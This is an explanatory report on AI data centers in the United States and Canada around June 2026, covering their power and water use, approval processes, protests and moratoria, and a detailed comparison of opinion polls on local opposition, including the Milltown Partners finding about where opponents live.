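# Polls and protests against AI data centers in the United States and Canada, June 2026

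## What AI data centers are and how the dispute stood in June 2026

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. As chatbots and other AI products spread in the 2020s, technology companies set out to build many data centers across the United States and Canada. By June 2026 those plans had caused a political dispute that reached from county meetings to the White House. Opponents on the left and the right cited electricity bills, water, secret deals and corporate power, and some objected to AI itself. Supporters, including the Trump administration, said the country needed the data centers to compete in AI and that they would bring construction work and tax revenue.

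### Computing, power and cooling

Data centers long predate the AI boom. When someone opens an email or loads a web page, the request travels over fiber-optic cable to a data center, where a computer called a server holds the file and sends it back. AI work takes more computing power. According to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a question to a chatbot goes to a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip suited to the complex mathematics of AI, and the GPU works out the reply on the spot.

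These chips do two kinds of work. Training feeds a model enormous quantities of data until it has learned the patterns in them, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Training keeps the hardware busy almost constantly. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that training servers work at about 80% of their capability, while inference servers, whose load depends on how many people are using them at that moment, will average about 20% in 2030. An idle AI server still draws roughly a fifth of its rated maximum power in the report's central case.

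The industry usually measures a data center's size in megawatts, based on how much electricity it can draw at one time. Scott puts a typical "enterprise" data center, which a single company runs for its own data, at 5 to 10 megawatts, equivalent to the annual consumption of 4,000 to 8,000 homes. A "hyperscale" center, the type that cloud and AI companies favor, is about 100 megawatts, equivalent to 81,000 homes. The American average was 40 megawatts in 2025, and industry forecasters expect 60 by 2028. The comparisons with homes assume that a site runs at full power all year, so they are upper limits rather than measured use.

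The biggest AI projects need well over 100 megawatts. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, notes that one AI campus can draw hundreds of megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city. Outside Regina, Saskatchewan, residents were contesting a 300-megawatt proposal in June 2026, according to Vancity Lookout (2026), a Vancouver news outlet. In Olds, Alberta, a developer wanted to put ten data centers beside a 1,400-megawatt gas plant.

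"Hyperscale" has no single definition, so two tallies of hyperscale sites can differ for that reason alone. Scott uses the word only for buildings of at least 100,000 square feet. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, sets the minimum at 10,000 square feet. The Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, counts any data center over 50 megawatts.

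Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 4.7% of all electricity in the United States in 2024 and will use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many AI chips companies will install, how long the chips will last and how heavily they will be used.

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which operators have to remove to keep the equipment from failing. Lawson and colleagues attribute about half of a data center's electricity use to computing equipment and typically another 40% to cooling. Pew Research Center cites an average of about 60% for the servers alone, which leaves less for cooling, and the split varies from building to building. Older designs blow chilled air between racks of servers. Many newer AI centers pipe chilled fluid to the chips or submerge whole servers in a cooling bath.

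Operators then have to remove the heat from the building, which involves a trade-off between water and electricity. Cooling towers carry heat away by evaporating water, which saves electricity, while air-cooled chillers use no water but more electricity. Closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water, need less of it than open ones. A developer who promises to spare a town's water may therefore plan to draw more electricity from its grid. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt American data center directly consumes as much water as 2,600 households. That is far below the 81,000 homes in Scott's comparison for electricity, though the estimate excludes the water used by distant power plants that supply the site. An individual center's water use can also differ greatly from the average, depending on its climate and cooling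 design.

### Who builds them and who approves them

Much of the money comes from a few companies. The largest American technology firms set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers, Bove (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are often involved in these disputes. Google and Amazon proposed data centers directly across from each other in New Florence, Missouri, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, according to Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate. Other builders specialize in renting space and equipment to smaller customers, an arrangement called colocation. In Vancouver, the Canadian telecommunications firm Telus planned two sites, which the property developer Westbank was to build, The Tyee (2026) reported.

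A data center needs approval from more than one authority. First, a zoning board, county commission or city council decides whether a parcel may hold that kind of building. This step can settle less than residents expect. Vancouver's planners listed the Telus proposals as "Bulk Data Storage", an established zoning category that applies whatever kind of data a building holds. The city told Vancity Lookout that electricity demand, cooling, noise and water use usually come up later, in the development permit, so the council may not yet have the details that worry residents when it considers the rezoning.

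Developers arrange electricity through a separate process. Most prefer to buy it from the local utility, which first checks whether its system can carry the new load on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights of the year. If it cannot, the developer waits for new lines or power plants. A state utility commission, which regulates the monopoly utilities, approves the rates that households and businesses pay, so it has a large say in who pays for those additions. Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plant, often gas-fired, on or beside the site. Lawson and colleagues note that state and local agencies typically handle the permits for these plants also.

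Water use involves still more government offices. Public water systems supply an estimated 97% of the water that American data centers use on site, so the town's own utility usually sells it. State law governs how much anyone may take from a river or aquifer. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) describes how Georgia's Environmental Protection Division handles water permits while its Public Service Commission reviews electricity rates. It also reports that the places south of Atlanta with the least water to spare are often where developers want to build.

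Above the local level, state legislatures write the tax exemptions that draw developers in, and they can order a moratorium, a temporary halt on new permits. Scott cites a count by the advocacy group Good Jobs First that found 36 states have subsidies specifically for data centers. The federal government has a comparatively small role in siting, since the Federal Power Act leaves most decisions about where power plants go to the states. The White House favors construction, but it cannot rezone local land. This limited federal role is a large part of why opponents spent so much of their time in county halls.

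### Where they are

The United States had more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 planned ones as of February 19, 2026, according to *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew analysis of an industry database (Seets and Radde, 2026). About 38% of Americans lived within five miles of an operating data center, and 42% lived within five miles of an operating or planned one.

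Most operating data centers (87%) are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, and 39% of planned ones are in counties that have no data centers. The South has nearly half of the planned sites and the Midwest about a quarter. Virginia has the most of both kinds, with 398 operating and 287 planned. Lawson and colleagues suggest that developers are moving to rural areas because they now wait too long for a power connection in established markets.

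Seets and Radde's "planned" group includes buildings under construction and "land banked" sites, where a company holds land for later use, so not all 1,500 will open. Analysts also disagree on what to count. Scott cites a total of more than 5,400 American data centers, while Rogers and colleagues cite about 4,200. More important for the argument over who lives near a data center, the database lists facilities but not their megawatts, so a small server building downtown counts the same as a campus that draws as much power as a city. Many of the 38% probably live near small facilities and may never have noticed them.

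### How to read the polls

Much of the evidence about the dispute comes from surveys, and their sampling methods differed. In a random sample, the pollster draws names, addresses or phone numbers by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys online, often for small rewards. Pollsters adjust opt-in samples to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but volunteers may still think differently from other people with the same traits.

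Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI laboratories, recruited the 6,872 registered voters for *Behind the Backlash* (2026) from online panels, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Heatmap's pollster instead reached 4,118 registered voters by "text-to-web", which means texting people a link to the questions. How close that comes to a random sample depends on where the phone numbers came from and who replies.

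The margin of error is how far a poll result might differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin at the 95% level is at most about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, in percentage points. This gives 2.9 for a survey of 1,129 likely voters, and Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) states a margin of 3 for a June survey of that size. The formula does not account for errors that arise when respondents volunteer instead of being randomly selected. Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 voters in early June, partly through an opt-in panel, and stated a margin of 1.93 points, as The Answer San Diego's *Poll* (2026) reported. That is the same margin the formula gives for a purely random sample, so for a poll of this type it is better read as a minimum.

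Margins of error can also be wider than the formula implies. The formula gives 1.2 points for Milltown's sample, but the firm stated 3. It had deliberately interviewed extra people in five states, and scaling such answers back to each state's true share of the country reduces precision. The change between two polls also has a wider margin than either poll alone, about 4 points if each has a margin of 3.

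Net support is the share in favor minus the share opposed. If 44% favor a project and 42% oppose it, net support is plus 2. If ten people in every hundred then switch from favor to opposition, support falls by 10 points but net support falls by 20, to minus 18. Headlines about net support can therefore make a drop in support look larger than it is.

Pollsters also asked different questions. Most of the June surveys measured local opposition, the share of people who say they would oppose a data center in their area, whether or not anyone has proposed one there. Rasmussen asked about "your community" after a sentence on the demand from AI. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked about a center in "your local area" that would support AI technology. Both mentioned AI, which gives respondents who dislike it a reason to object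 that has little to do with their neighborhood.

### June 2026, by date

When the month began, Governor Janet Mills of Maine had already vetoed one statewide moratorium. Bove counted more than 120 proposals for local ones, in 38 states, by late June. The main events of the month ran as follows:

- June 2: Heatmap began publishing the results of its late-May poll, a date that follows from Meyer (2026), in *The Backlash to the Boom*, the outlet's own newsletter.
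- June 4: the New York Legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which then awaited the governor's signature, as Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026) set out.
- June 17: the University of Virginia's National Security Institute released its survey of more than 3,200 adults.
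- June 18: Humans First, a conservative group, called a nationwide day of protest for July 18, in an announcement that Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) carried first.
- June 22: Milltown Partners released its poll on who opposes data centers and why.
- June 27: nearly 1,000 people, by The Tyee's count, joined Vancouver's second march against the Telus sites, on the same day as protests in 13 other Canadian cities.

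## The surveys that recorded the swing against local data centers

The poll that Heatmap began publishing on June 2 was the third in a series that has asked the same question since August 2025. Over that time, opinion turned against local data centers so fast that several pollsters said they had never seen anything like it. Other surveys also found opposition growing. Polls taken within a few weeks of each other in early summer put it anywhere from 34% to 71%, mostly because the pollsters asked about it in different ways.

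### The Heatmap series

Embold Research, a polling firm, runs the Heatmap Pro surveys for Heatmap. It asks registered voters whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. In February 2026, 51% were opposed. By late May, opposition had reached 71% and support had dropped to 21%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

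A fourth poll ran from August 8 to 13, 2026. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 75% of the 2,045 voters polled were opposed, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Embold sent voters a link by text message, as it had in May. Heatmap kept the wording the same in all four polls, so a change in the question cannot explain the trend.

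Opposition grew by 9 points in the six months to February, by 20 in the next three months and by 4 in the three months after that. The margin of error on the difference between the May and August polls is about 2.8 points, so the last increase is probably real but small. Strong opposition rose from 55% to 61% over the summer. Strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year.

Between August 2025 and May 2026, support fell by 22 points and opposition rose by 29. Net support therefore went from plus 1 to minus 50, a swing of 51 points. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reported Heatmap's own figure as 49. Rounding could just barely explain the difference. Each of the four published shares may be off by up to half a point, so the true swing could be anywhere from 49 to 53, but it would be 49 only if all four rounding errors had inflated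 the published result. Rounding would explain the difference more easily if Heatmap calculated each total by adding "strongly" and "somewhat" shares that it had already rounded, because each total could then be off by a full point.

TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reported that public support had fallen 49 points in nine months. That is impossible, because support started at 43%.

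In August, Heatmap's executive editor, Robinson Meyer, wrote that Americans had moved 33 points against data centers in a year. This figure counts only the rise in opposition, from 42% to 75%, whereas the 49-point swing Heatmap reported in May measured the change in net support. Opposition had grown since May, although comparing the two figures could suggest that it had eased. Meyer also put net support at minus 43 among Republicans, minus 65 among independents and minus 75 among Democrats, which implies roughly minus 60 overall. By the May measure, the swing over the full year was about 60 points.

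Justin Slaughter, an executive at the investment firm Paradigm, concluded that opponents were turning supporters into opponents, not just neutrals, Common Dreams reported. Embold drew a new sample each time, so its polls cannot track individual voters, but the totals fit his conclusion. Opposition rose 29 points between August 2025 and May 2026. The share on neither side fell from 15% to 8%, which could account for at most 7 of those points, and the other 22 match the drop in support.

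### Other surveys that repeated their questions

Change Research, an online polling firm, has a longer record. It asked registered voters about data centers anywhere in the United States, in their local area, and on property near their home. The results below come from its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

| Where the data center would go | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
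|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 65% support, 14% oppose | 45% support, 42% oppose | 36% support, 53% oppose |
| Local area | 51% support, 26% oppose | 36% support, 52% oppose | 25–26% support, 65% oppose |
| Property near home | 37% support, 40% oppose | 23% support, 64% oppose | 17–18% support, 73–74% oppose |

In every survey, people objected more to data centers closer to home. In April 2026, opposition was about 20 percentage points higher for data centers near people's homes than for those in the country as a whole. This pattern is consistent with NIMBYism, which means opposing a project near home while accepting it elsewhere.

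Opposition to building data centers anywhere in the country rose by 39 points in 13 months, the same increase as for opposition to building them locally. If voters had only wanted the buildings put somewhere else, national opposition should have risen much less. By April, a majority opposed construction even when no location was specified.

Change Research found local opposition at 26% in March 2025 and 52% that December. Heatmap's August figure, 42%, falls between them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated pollsters, because Embold, which polls for Heatmap, is Change Research's nonpartisan arm. Any flaw the two share in how they find respondents would affect both series.

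The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center provides a better check, with surveys it commissioned from a different company, SSRS. Opposition to new data centers "in their area" rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19 (margin of error 3.5 points). Support fell from 21% to 14%, so net support fell by 19 points in about four months. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes the 12-point increase in opposition as the largest shift on any of its AI questions.

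Opposition was lower in Politico's poll but rose steeply. The share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home went from 28% in January to 50% in October, the highest since Politico began asking, according to its *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). None of the other series specifies a distance in miles.

Pew asked about the effects of data centers rather than whether people wanted one. The share of adults who called them mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) also reports a rise from 39% to 54% for the environment and from 38% to 50% for home energy costs. The "mostly bad" share grew by 9 points for local jobs and tax revenue, the industry's main selling points, but stayed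 below a quarter. A majority said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center operating in their area.

Opposition grew more slowly in Georgia, where it reached 47% in the spring of 2026, 5 points more than in December, according to Pluribus News. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the pollster Charles Franklin of Marquette Law School called the backlash the fastest development in 15 years of the school's polling there. He attributed this to data centers having very active opponents and almost no visible defenders. Political scientists have found that people change their minds much more when they hear only one side. The polls cited here do not test Franklin's explanation, but it would help account for such a large swing on a subject few voters had thought about before.

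### Gallup's sample and the June readings

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026 and found 71% opposed, two months before Heatmap reached the same figure. Accounts of the sample differ because Gallup ran two surveys. The 71% comes from telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,000 adults on March 2–18, with a margin of error of 4 points (Gallup, 2026). Gallup ran the second survey online in April with members of its standing panel, and 2,054 responded, according to The Verge Today's *AI data centers Gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026). The April survey asked people for their reasons (Gallup, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

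Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their own area. It found that 27% were in favor (7% strongly), 48% were strongly opposed, and 3% gave no opinion.

Several more polls appeared in June. A Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,531 people, conducted over six days ending June 8, found that one in three approved of the fast pace of construction and that most would oppose a data center in their own community, Volcovici and Lange reported for Reuters. The University of Virginia's survey found local support "closer to 20%", close to Heatmap's 21% in May. The university's National Security Institute contrasted this with a little less than half six months earlier, but that earlier figure came from other nationwide polls. The level of support is useful evidence, but the size of the drop is less certain because it may partly reflect different questions.

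CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that more Americans opposed than favored data centers in their area, and that most did not feel they knew a lot about data centers.

Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found the highest support of these surveys. In its June 21–23 poll, 52% of likely voters opposed a data center in their community and 39% favored one, almost twice the support Heatmap had found a month earlier.

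### Why the polls disagree

The two polls furthest apart in early summer were Heatmap's in late May, which found 71% opposed, and one that Milltown Partners published on June 22, which found 34% opposed and 38% in support. Both firms surveyed registered voters. Every repeated survey shows opposition hardening over the same period, so it cannot have halved in under a month, and the gap must come from the polls themselves.

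The biggest factor seems to be how easily respondents could avoid taking a side. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. Gallup offered four choices, two for and two against, and recorded "no opinion" for the few who gave none of them. One way to compare such polls is by the share opposed among those who took a side, which the last column below shows.

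| Poll (2026) | Support | Oppose | Neither | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 21% | 49% | 30% | 70% |
| Gallup, March | 27% | 71% | 3% | 72% |
| Change Research, April, local area | 25–26% | 65% | 9–10% | 72% |
| Heatmap, May | 21% | 71% | 8% | 77% |
| Milltown Partners, published in June | 38% | 34% | 28% | 47% |
| Rasmussen Reports, June | 39% | 52% | 9% | 57% |
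| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 14% | 61% | 25% | 81% |

The three spring polls reported 49%, 71% and 65%, but their results differ by only about two points among people who took a side. This comparison assumes that undecided people would split the same way as everyone else if pressed, which may be wrong. Still, the close agreement suggests that Annenberg and Gallup were measuring much the same opinion in March, despite the 22-point gap between their headline figures.

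Two other differences among the same three polls, random selection and whether they surveyed voters or adults, seem to have mattered less. Gallup telephoned a random sample of all adults, SSRS interviewed adult citizens mostly online, and Change Research polled registered voters online. If either difference had a large effect, the results should have diverged more, although opposite errors could have canceled out.

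Milltown's and Rasmussen's results still differ from the other polls when the undecided are left out. Milltown's result looks more like responses to a question about data centers nationally than to one about a local project. Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026) reports that in a June poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, 43% of voters supported data centers nationally and 34% opposed them, but more opposed than supported them in their own community. That 34% national opposition is still well below the 53% that Change Research found in April, and some of the disagreement between firms remains unexplained.

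Distance clearly matters within a single survey, as the Change Research table shows, but it is a poor guide to differences between pollsters. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reported that 63% of respondents in an October 2026 CNBC poll did not want a data center within 10 miles of home. Politico asked about a distance of three miles that same month and found 50% opposed. If distance explained the gap, Politico should have found more opposition than CNBC, so the choice of answers or some other difference in method must have outweighed it.

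Mentioning AI made little difference in an April poll by Change Research, which included the mention in the question for some respondents and omitted it for others. National opposition was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and the local results barely differed. The rest of a question's introduction may matter more. Rasmussen's opening sentence described data centers as "needed to meet the demand" from AI, which gives respondents a reason to say yes. In early May, the polling firm RMG Research introduced data centers as the systems behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 16% strongly favored one in their community, close to Rasmussen's 15% in June and about twice Gallup's 7%. Because these were separate polls and not a controlled test, the introductions are only a likely cause of the gap with Gallup.

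Rasmussen was also the only one of these firms to survey likely voters, a narrower group than registered voters or adults. Readers cannot separate the effect of that choice from the effect of its introduction using the published totals.

### What holds despite the differences, and the trend to December

Opposition rose in every series above. A pollster's habits tend to affect its earlier and later results alike, so they distort the change in opposition less than the level. The pace was also similar across pollsters. Heatmap's opposition figure rose by an average of 2.8 points a month over its full year, Change Research's local figure by 3, Annenberg's by about 3 and Politico's by about 2.4. These similar rates are stronger evidence of a real shift than any single headline percentage.

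Opponents also felt more strongly than supporters in every poll that measured intensity. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 61% to 4% in Heatmap's August poll and by 48% to 7% in Gallup's. Even with Rasmussen's more favorable wording, the figures were 35% and 15% in June.

Respondents opposed data centers more than other kinds of local development. In August 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, published a poll that asked about ten kinds. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* reports 26% support and 46% opposition for data centers. Every other kind had more supporters than opponents, including warehouses (44% to 23%) and power plants or other electric infrastructure (35% to 33%). In a Gallup poll in March, 71% opposed a data center in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Differences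 between pollsters cannot affect either comparison, since the same people answered both questions in each survey.

The exact level of opposition is much less certain. Heatmap's 75% and ITIF's 46% both date from August. More than a quarter of ITIF's respondents took neither side, so its figure leaves out many people who might lean against a data center if pressed. Heatmap's figure may include some people whose views are weak. "Three-quarters of Americans" fairly summarizes Heatmap's poll of registered voters, but it is too precise for the whole country. Most, but not all, national polls found a majority against local data centers by the summer.

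The polls also measured reactions to a hypothetical project, often among people who knew little about data centers. Residents may judge a real proposal differently when it comes with a particular site, a company and an offer of tax revenue, so national results cannot predict how a given town will decide.

Opposition kept growing through the fall, though probably more slowly than in the spring. An Economist/YouGov poll in late August found nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed to a data center in their community (YouGov, *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026), up from 60% in late spring. In the October CNBC poll, 63% of voters did not want a data center near home and only 13% supported one.

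Rasmussen asked again on November 15–17, two weeks after the midterm elections. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* shows that 57% of 1,045 likely voters opposed a data center in their community and 35% supported one. Opposition had risen 5 points since June, slightly more than the margin of error on the change, about 4.2 points. That is roughly one point a month, close to the pace Heatmap recorded between May and August and far below its nearly seven points a month between February and May. As of early December 2026, none of these series had recorded a fall in opposition.

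## The Milltown Partners poll on where opponents live

Milltown Partners found less local opposition than almost any other pollster, but the press focused on a different figure from its survey. Reporters wrote on June 22 that only 8% of people who opposed data centers lived near one, and concluded that most of the backlash was not coming from neighbors. The figure supports a narrower conclusion than they drew, and published accounts disagree about which people it describes.

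### The survey and its results

Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters online between May 10 and May 20, 2026. It interviewed extra people in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina because these states have both data center construction and important elections.

Milltown Partners advises AI labs and has more than 180 staff. Best in Brussels' *Milltown Partners* (2026), an entry in a guide to public affairs firms, lists CoreWeave, which runs AI data centers, among the firm's key clients. Milltown wanted to learn which messages would move public opinion, and a finding that opposition is national suits a firm that sells communications campaigns. *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), advice to developers from the Canadian consultancy StrategyCorp, used the poll to argue that a campaign aimed only at immediate neighbors was unlikely to work. Some of the poll's results were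 less welcome to the industry.

In the poll, 38% of respondents said they would support a data center near their home, 34% said they would oppose one and 28% took neither side. Forty-nine percent favored a moratorium on new construction, 16% opposed it, 27% were neutral and 8% did not know. Therefore, at least 15% of respondents favored a moratorium but did not oppose a data center near their home. These respondents were probably not motivated by concern for their own neighborhood, though some may only have wanted rules in place before building resumed.

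Energy bills were the most common concern (67%), followed by the belief that the gains would go to companies (59%), water use (57%), house prices (55%), noise (36%) and appearance (24%). Bove attributes the first two figures to all voters, while StrategyCorp presents all six as opponents' reasons. If Bove is right, at least a third of voters worried about energy bills but did not oppose a data center near home.

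### Who the 8% are

Axios, which received the results first, reports that 8% of opponents said they knew of at least one data center near their home. Bove writes that 8% of opponents "actually live near one", which treats knowing of a nearby data center as the same thing as living near one. The same article later applies the 8% to all Americans, saying that 23% think there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who know for sure. Milltown's public web page for the study does not give the figure.

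Both versions could be true if opponents were exactly as likely as other people to know of a data center nearby, but another detail in StrategyCorp's account makes that unlikely. Supporters were reportedly "almost four times more likely" than opponents to have one in their community, which suggests about 30% of supporters did. Supporters made up 38% of the sample, so those with a data center nearby would be about 11% of all voters. Opponents with one nearby add nearly 3%, bringing the total to 14% before counting anyone who took neither side, so the figure for all voters cannot be 8%.

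Axios's version is therefore probably right, and Bove probably applied the opponents' figure to the whole sample by mistake. This isn't certain, because StrategyCorp was summarizing another firm's research and "in their community" may cover a wider area than "near their home". But if 8% were correct for both opponents and all voters, at most 14% of supporters could have a data center nearby, which is less than twice the opponents' share and well short of four times.

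The 8% is also imprecise. It comes from roughly 2,300 opponents, and if the extra interviews widen the margin of error as much for them as for the full sample, the margin is almost 3 points. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 5% to 11%.

### Why the share for everyone matters

The share of opponents who live near a data center means little unless it is compared with the share of all Americans who do. Few Americans, whatever their opinion of data centers, know of one near their home, so few opponents will either.

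Suppose Bove's figure for everyone is correct after all. Out of 1,000 voters, 80 would know of a data center nearby, and 340 would oppose one near home. Eight percent of those 340 opponents is about 27. So 27 of the 80 voters with a data center nearby would be opponents, or 34%, the same share as among voters in general. Opponents would therefore live no farther from data centers than anyone else.

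Suppose instead that all 80 of those voters were opponents. They would still be only 24% of the 340 opponents, and a reporter could write that three-quarters of opponents had no data center nearby. Most opponents can therefore have no data center nearby even if everyone who lives near one is an opponent.

The general relationship is:

(share of opponents with one nearby) ÷ (share of everyone with one nearby) = (opposition among people with one nearby) ÷ (opposition among everyone)

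If the left side equals 1, nearness and opposition are unrelated, and if it is below 1, people with a data center nearby are less opposed than average. The table compares Bove's figure for everyone with the one implied by StrategyCorp's ratio. The second column is a range because the answers of people who took neither side are unknown. The low end is the figure if none of them know of a data center nearby, and the high end uses the 23% of all voters who think there might be one.

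| Per 1,000 voters | If 8% of everyone knows of one nearby | If about 30% of supporters do |
|---|---|---|
| Know of one nearby | 80 | 141–230 |
| Opponents among them | 27 | 27 |
| Opposition among those who know of one | 34% | 12–19% |
| Opposition among everyone else | 34% | 36–41% |

The last column shows the better-supported reading. On that reading, people who know of a data center nearby are much less likely than others to oppose one, so opponents are less likely than average to know of one nearby.

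A Politico poll of 2,093 adults in January 2026 found a similar pattern. Among people living within a mile of a data center, 53% would support building a new one, compared with 31% of those living 20 miles or more away. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) suggests that urban voters who are used to data centers accept more of them, while people in less populated areas are seeing them for the first time.

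Familiarity is only one possible explanation. Developers may have chosen places where they expected little resistance, or the people who live near data centers may differ in other ways. Global Strategy Group found young men among the most favorable voters, at net plus 15, so a neighborhood with many young men might look more welcoming regardless of its experience with data centers. The Politico result also predates the spring, when opinion turned sharply, so the gap between people who live near data centers and those who live farther away may have changed.

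### Knowing of a data center and living near one

Milltown's figure describes what people know, and many know very little about data centers. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 25% of adults had heard or read nothing about them. In Global Strategy Group's April survey, one voter in five had heard nothing about them and did not know where the nearest one was. Plautz and Marshall report that roughly a quarter of Politico's respondents did not know what a data center was or were wrong about its main function. Some chose the description of a place where the public can play virtual reality games.

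If opponents were spread across the country like everyone else, about 38% of them would live within five miles of an operating data center. That is nearly five times the share who told Milltown they knew of one near home. Part of the gap may arise because many people would not call five miles "near". Much of the rest probably comes from people who have never noticed the building.

Pew compared the opinions of people who live near existing or planned data centers with those of people who do not. Seets and Radde report that the two groups were about equally likely to have heard of data centers and had similar views of how they affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. The survey covered 8,512 adults, far more than most polls on the subject. It is the best evidence that living near a data center, as opposed to knowing about it, has little effect on opinion.

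Pew's published comparison covers awareness of data centers and their expected effects, but not whether people would accept another one. A town council would want to know that too, because two people who agree that a data center brings jobs and raises bills can still vote differently on the next one.

The comparison also combines people who live near small facilities with people who live near large campuses, so it could easily miss a strong effect that a large campus has on its own neighbors. If one neighbor in ten lived beside such a campus, and those people were 20 points more negative than the rest, the average for all neighbors would shift by only 2 points. The margin of error on a comparison between Pew's two groups is about 3 points.

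Local fights usually concern data centers that have been proposed but not built, so a rural resident fighting one may truthfully tell a pollster that no data center operates nearby. Global Strategy Group used Heatmap's records to distinguish counties with existing, planned or contested data centers. Voters in counties with existing or planned data centers held much the same views as voters nationally. In rural counties with contested projects, 34% of voters viewed data centers favorably and 46% unfavorably, compared with 39% and 35% nationally.

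The rural result comes from only 272 interviews, but the 11-point difference in unfavorable views is larger than sampling error would normally produce. A county counted as contested if it had observed opposition, a canceled project, a project stopped by local government or an ordinance restricting data centers. The category therefore partly selects for places where people already objected, and the difference does not show that a proposal makes people hostile. Opinion in urban and suburban counties with contested projects was close to the national average.

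### Whether views of AI predict opposition better

Milltown explains the pattern by saying that people's views of AI and large technology companies predict opposition better than how close they live to a data center. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* quotes the firm's conclusion that opposition is "not primarily driven by proximity" but by broader concerns, including economic fairness. Public First (2026), which ran Politico's January poll, similarly found in slides for ITIF that people who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers.

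Redmond Channel Partner took Milltown's finding as a challenge to the idea that the resistance is simply NIMBYism. Opponents' current distance from a data center cannot settle that question, because Milltown asked about a hypothetical data center near home, which a NIMBY would oppose even if the nearest existing one were 50 miles away. Milltown's moratorium result is better evidence against a purely local explanation, because a pause would apply to places where respondents do not live.

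Distance from a data center also doesn't measure exposure to every harm. A utility can spread the cost of new power lines and plants over its whole territory, so households far from a data center could help pay for them. Someone who has never seen a data center might therefore have a practical reason to worry about energy bills.

Nearness also tends to look less important in a comparison of predictors because so few people know of a data center nearby. Suppose that having one nearby and disliking AI each raised the chance of opposing a project by 30 percentage points. If 8% of voters had one nearby and half disliked AI, nearness would account for about 3% of the variation in opposition and dislike of AI for about 10%. Dislike of AI would look more than three times as important, although both had the same effect on the people concerned. Neither Axios nor Redmond Channel Partner reports which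 statistic Milltown used, so it is unclear how much this problem affects the firm's comparison.

A correlation between two opinions also doesn't show what causes it. Dislike of AI may turn people against data centers, a fight over a local data center may turn them against AI, or distrust of large companies could produce both. How much people have heard about data centers may also matter. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*, 67% of adults who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. News coverage might have made the first group more negative, or people who were already worried might have followed the news more closely.

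The link between views of AI and opposition to data centers could shrink if the analysis accounted for other beliefs. In *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When the researcher, Stephen Ansolabehere, accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the estimated strength of that link fell by about half.

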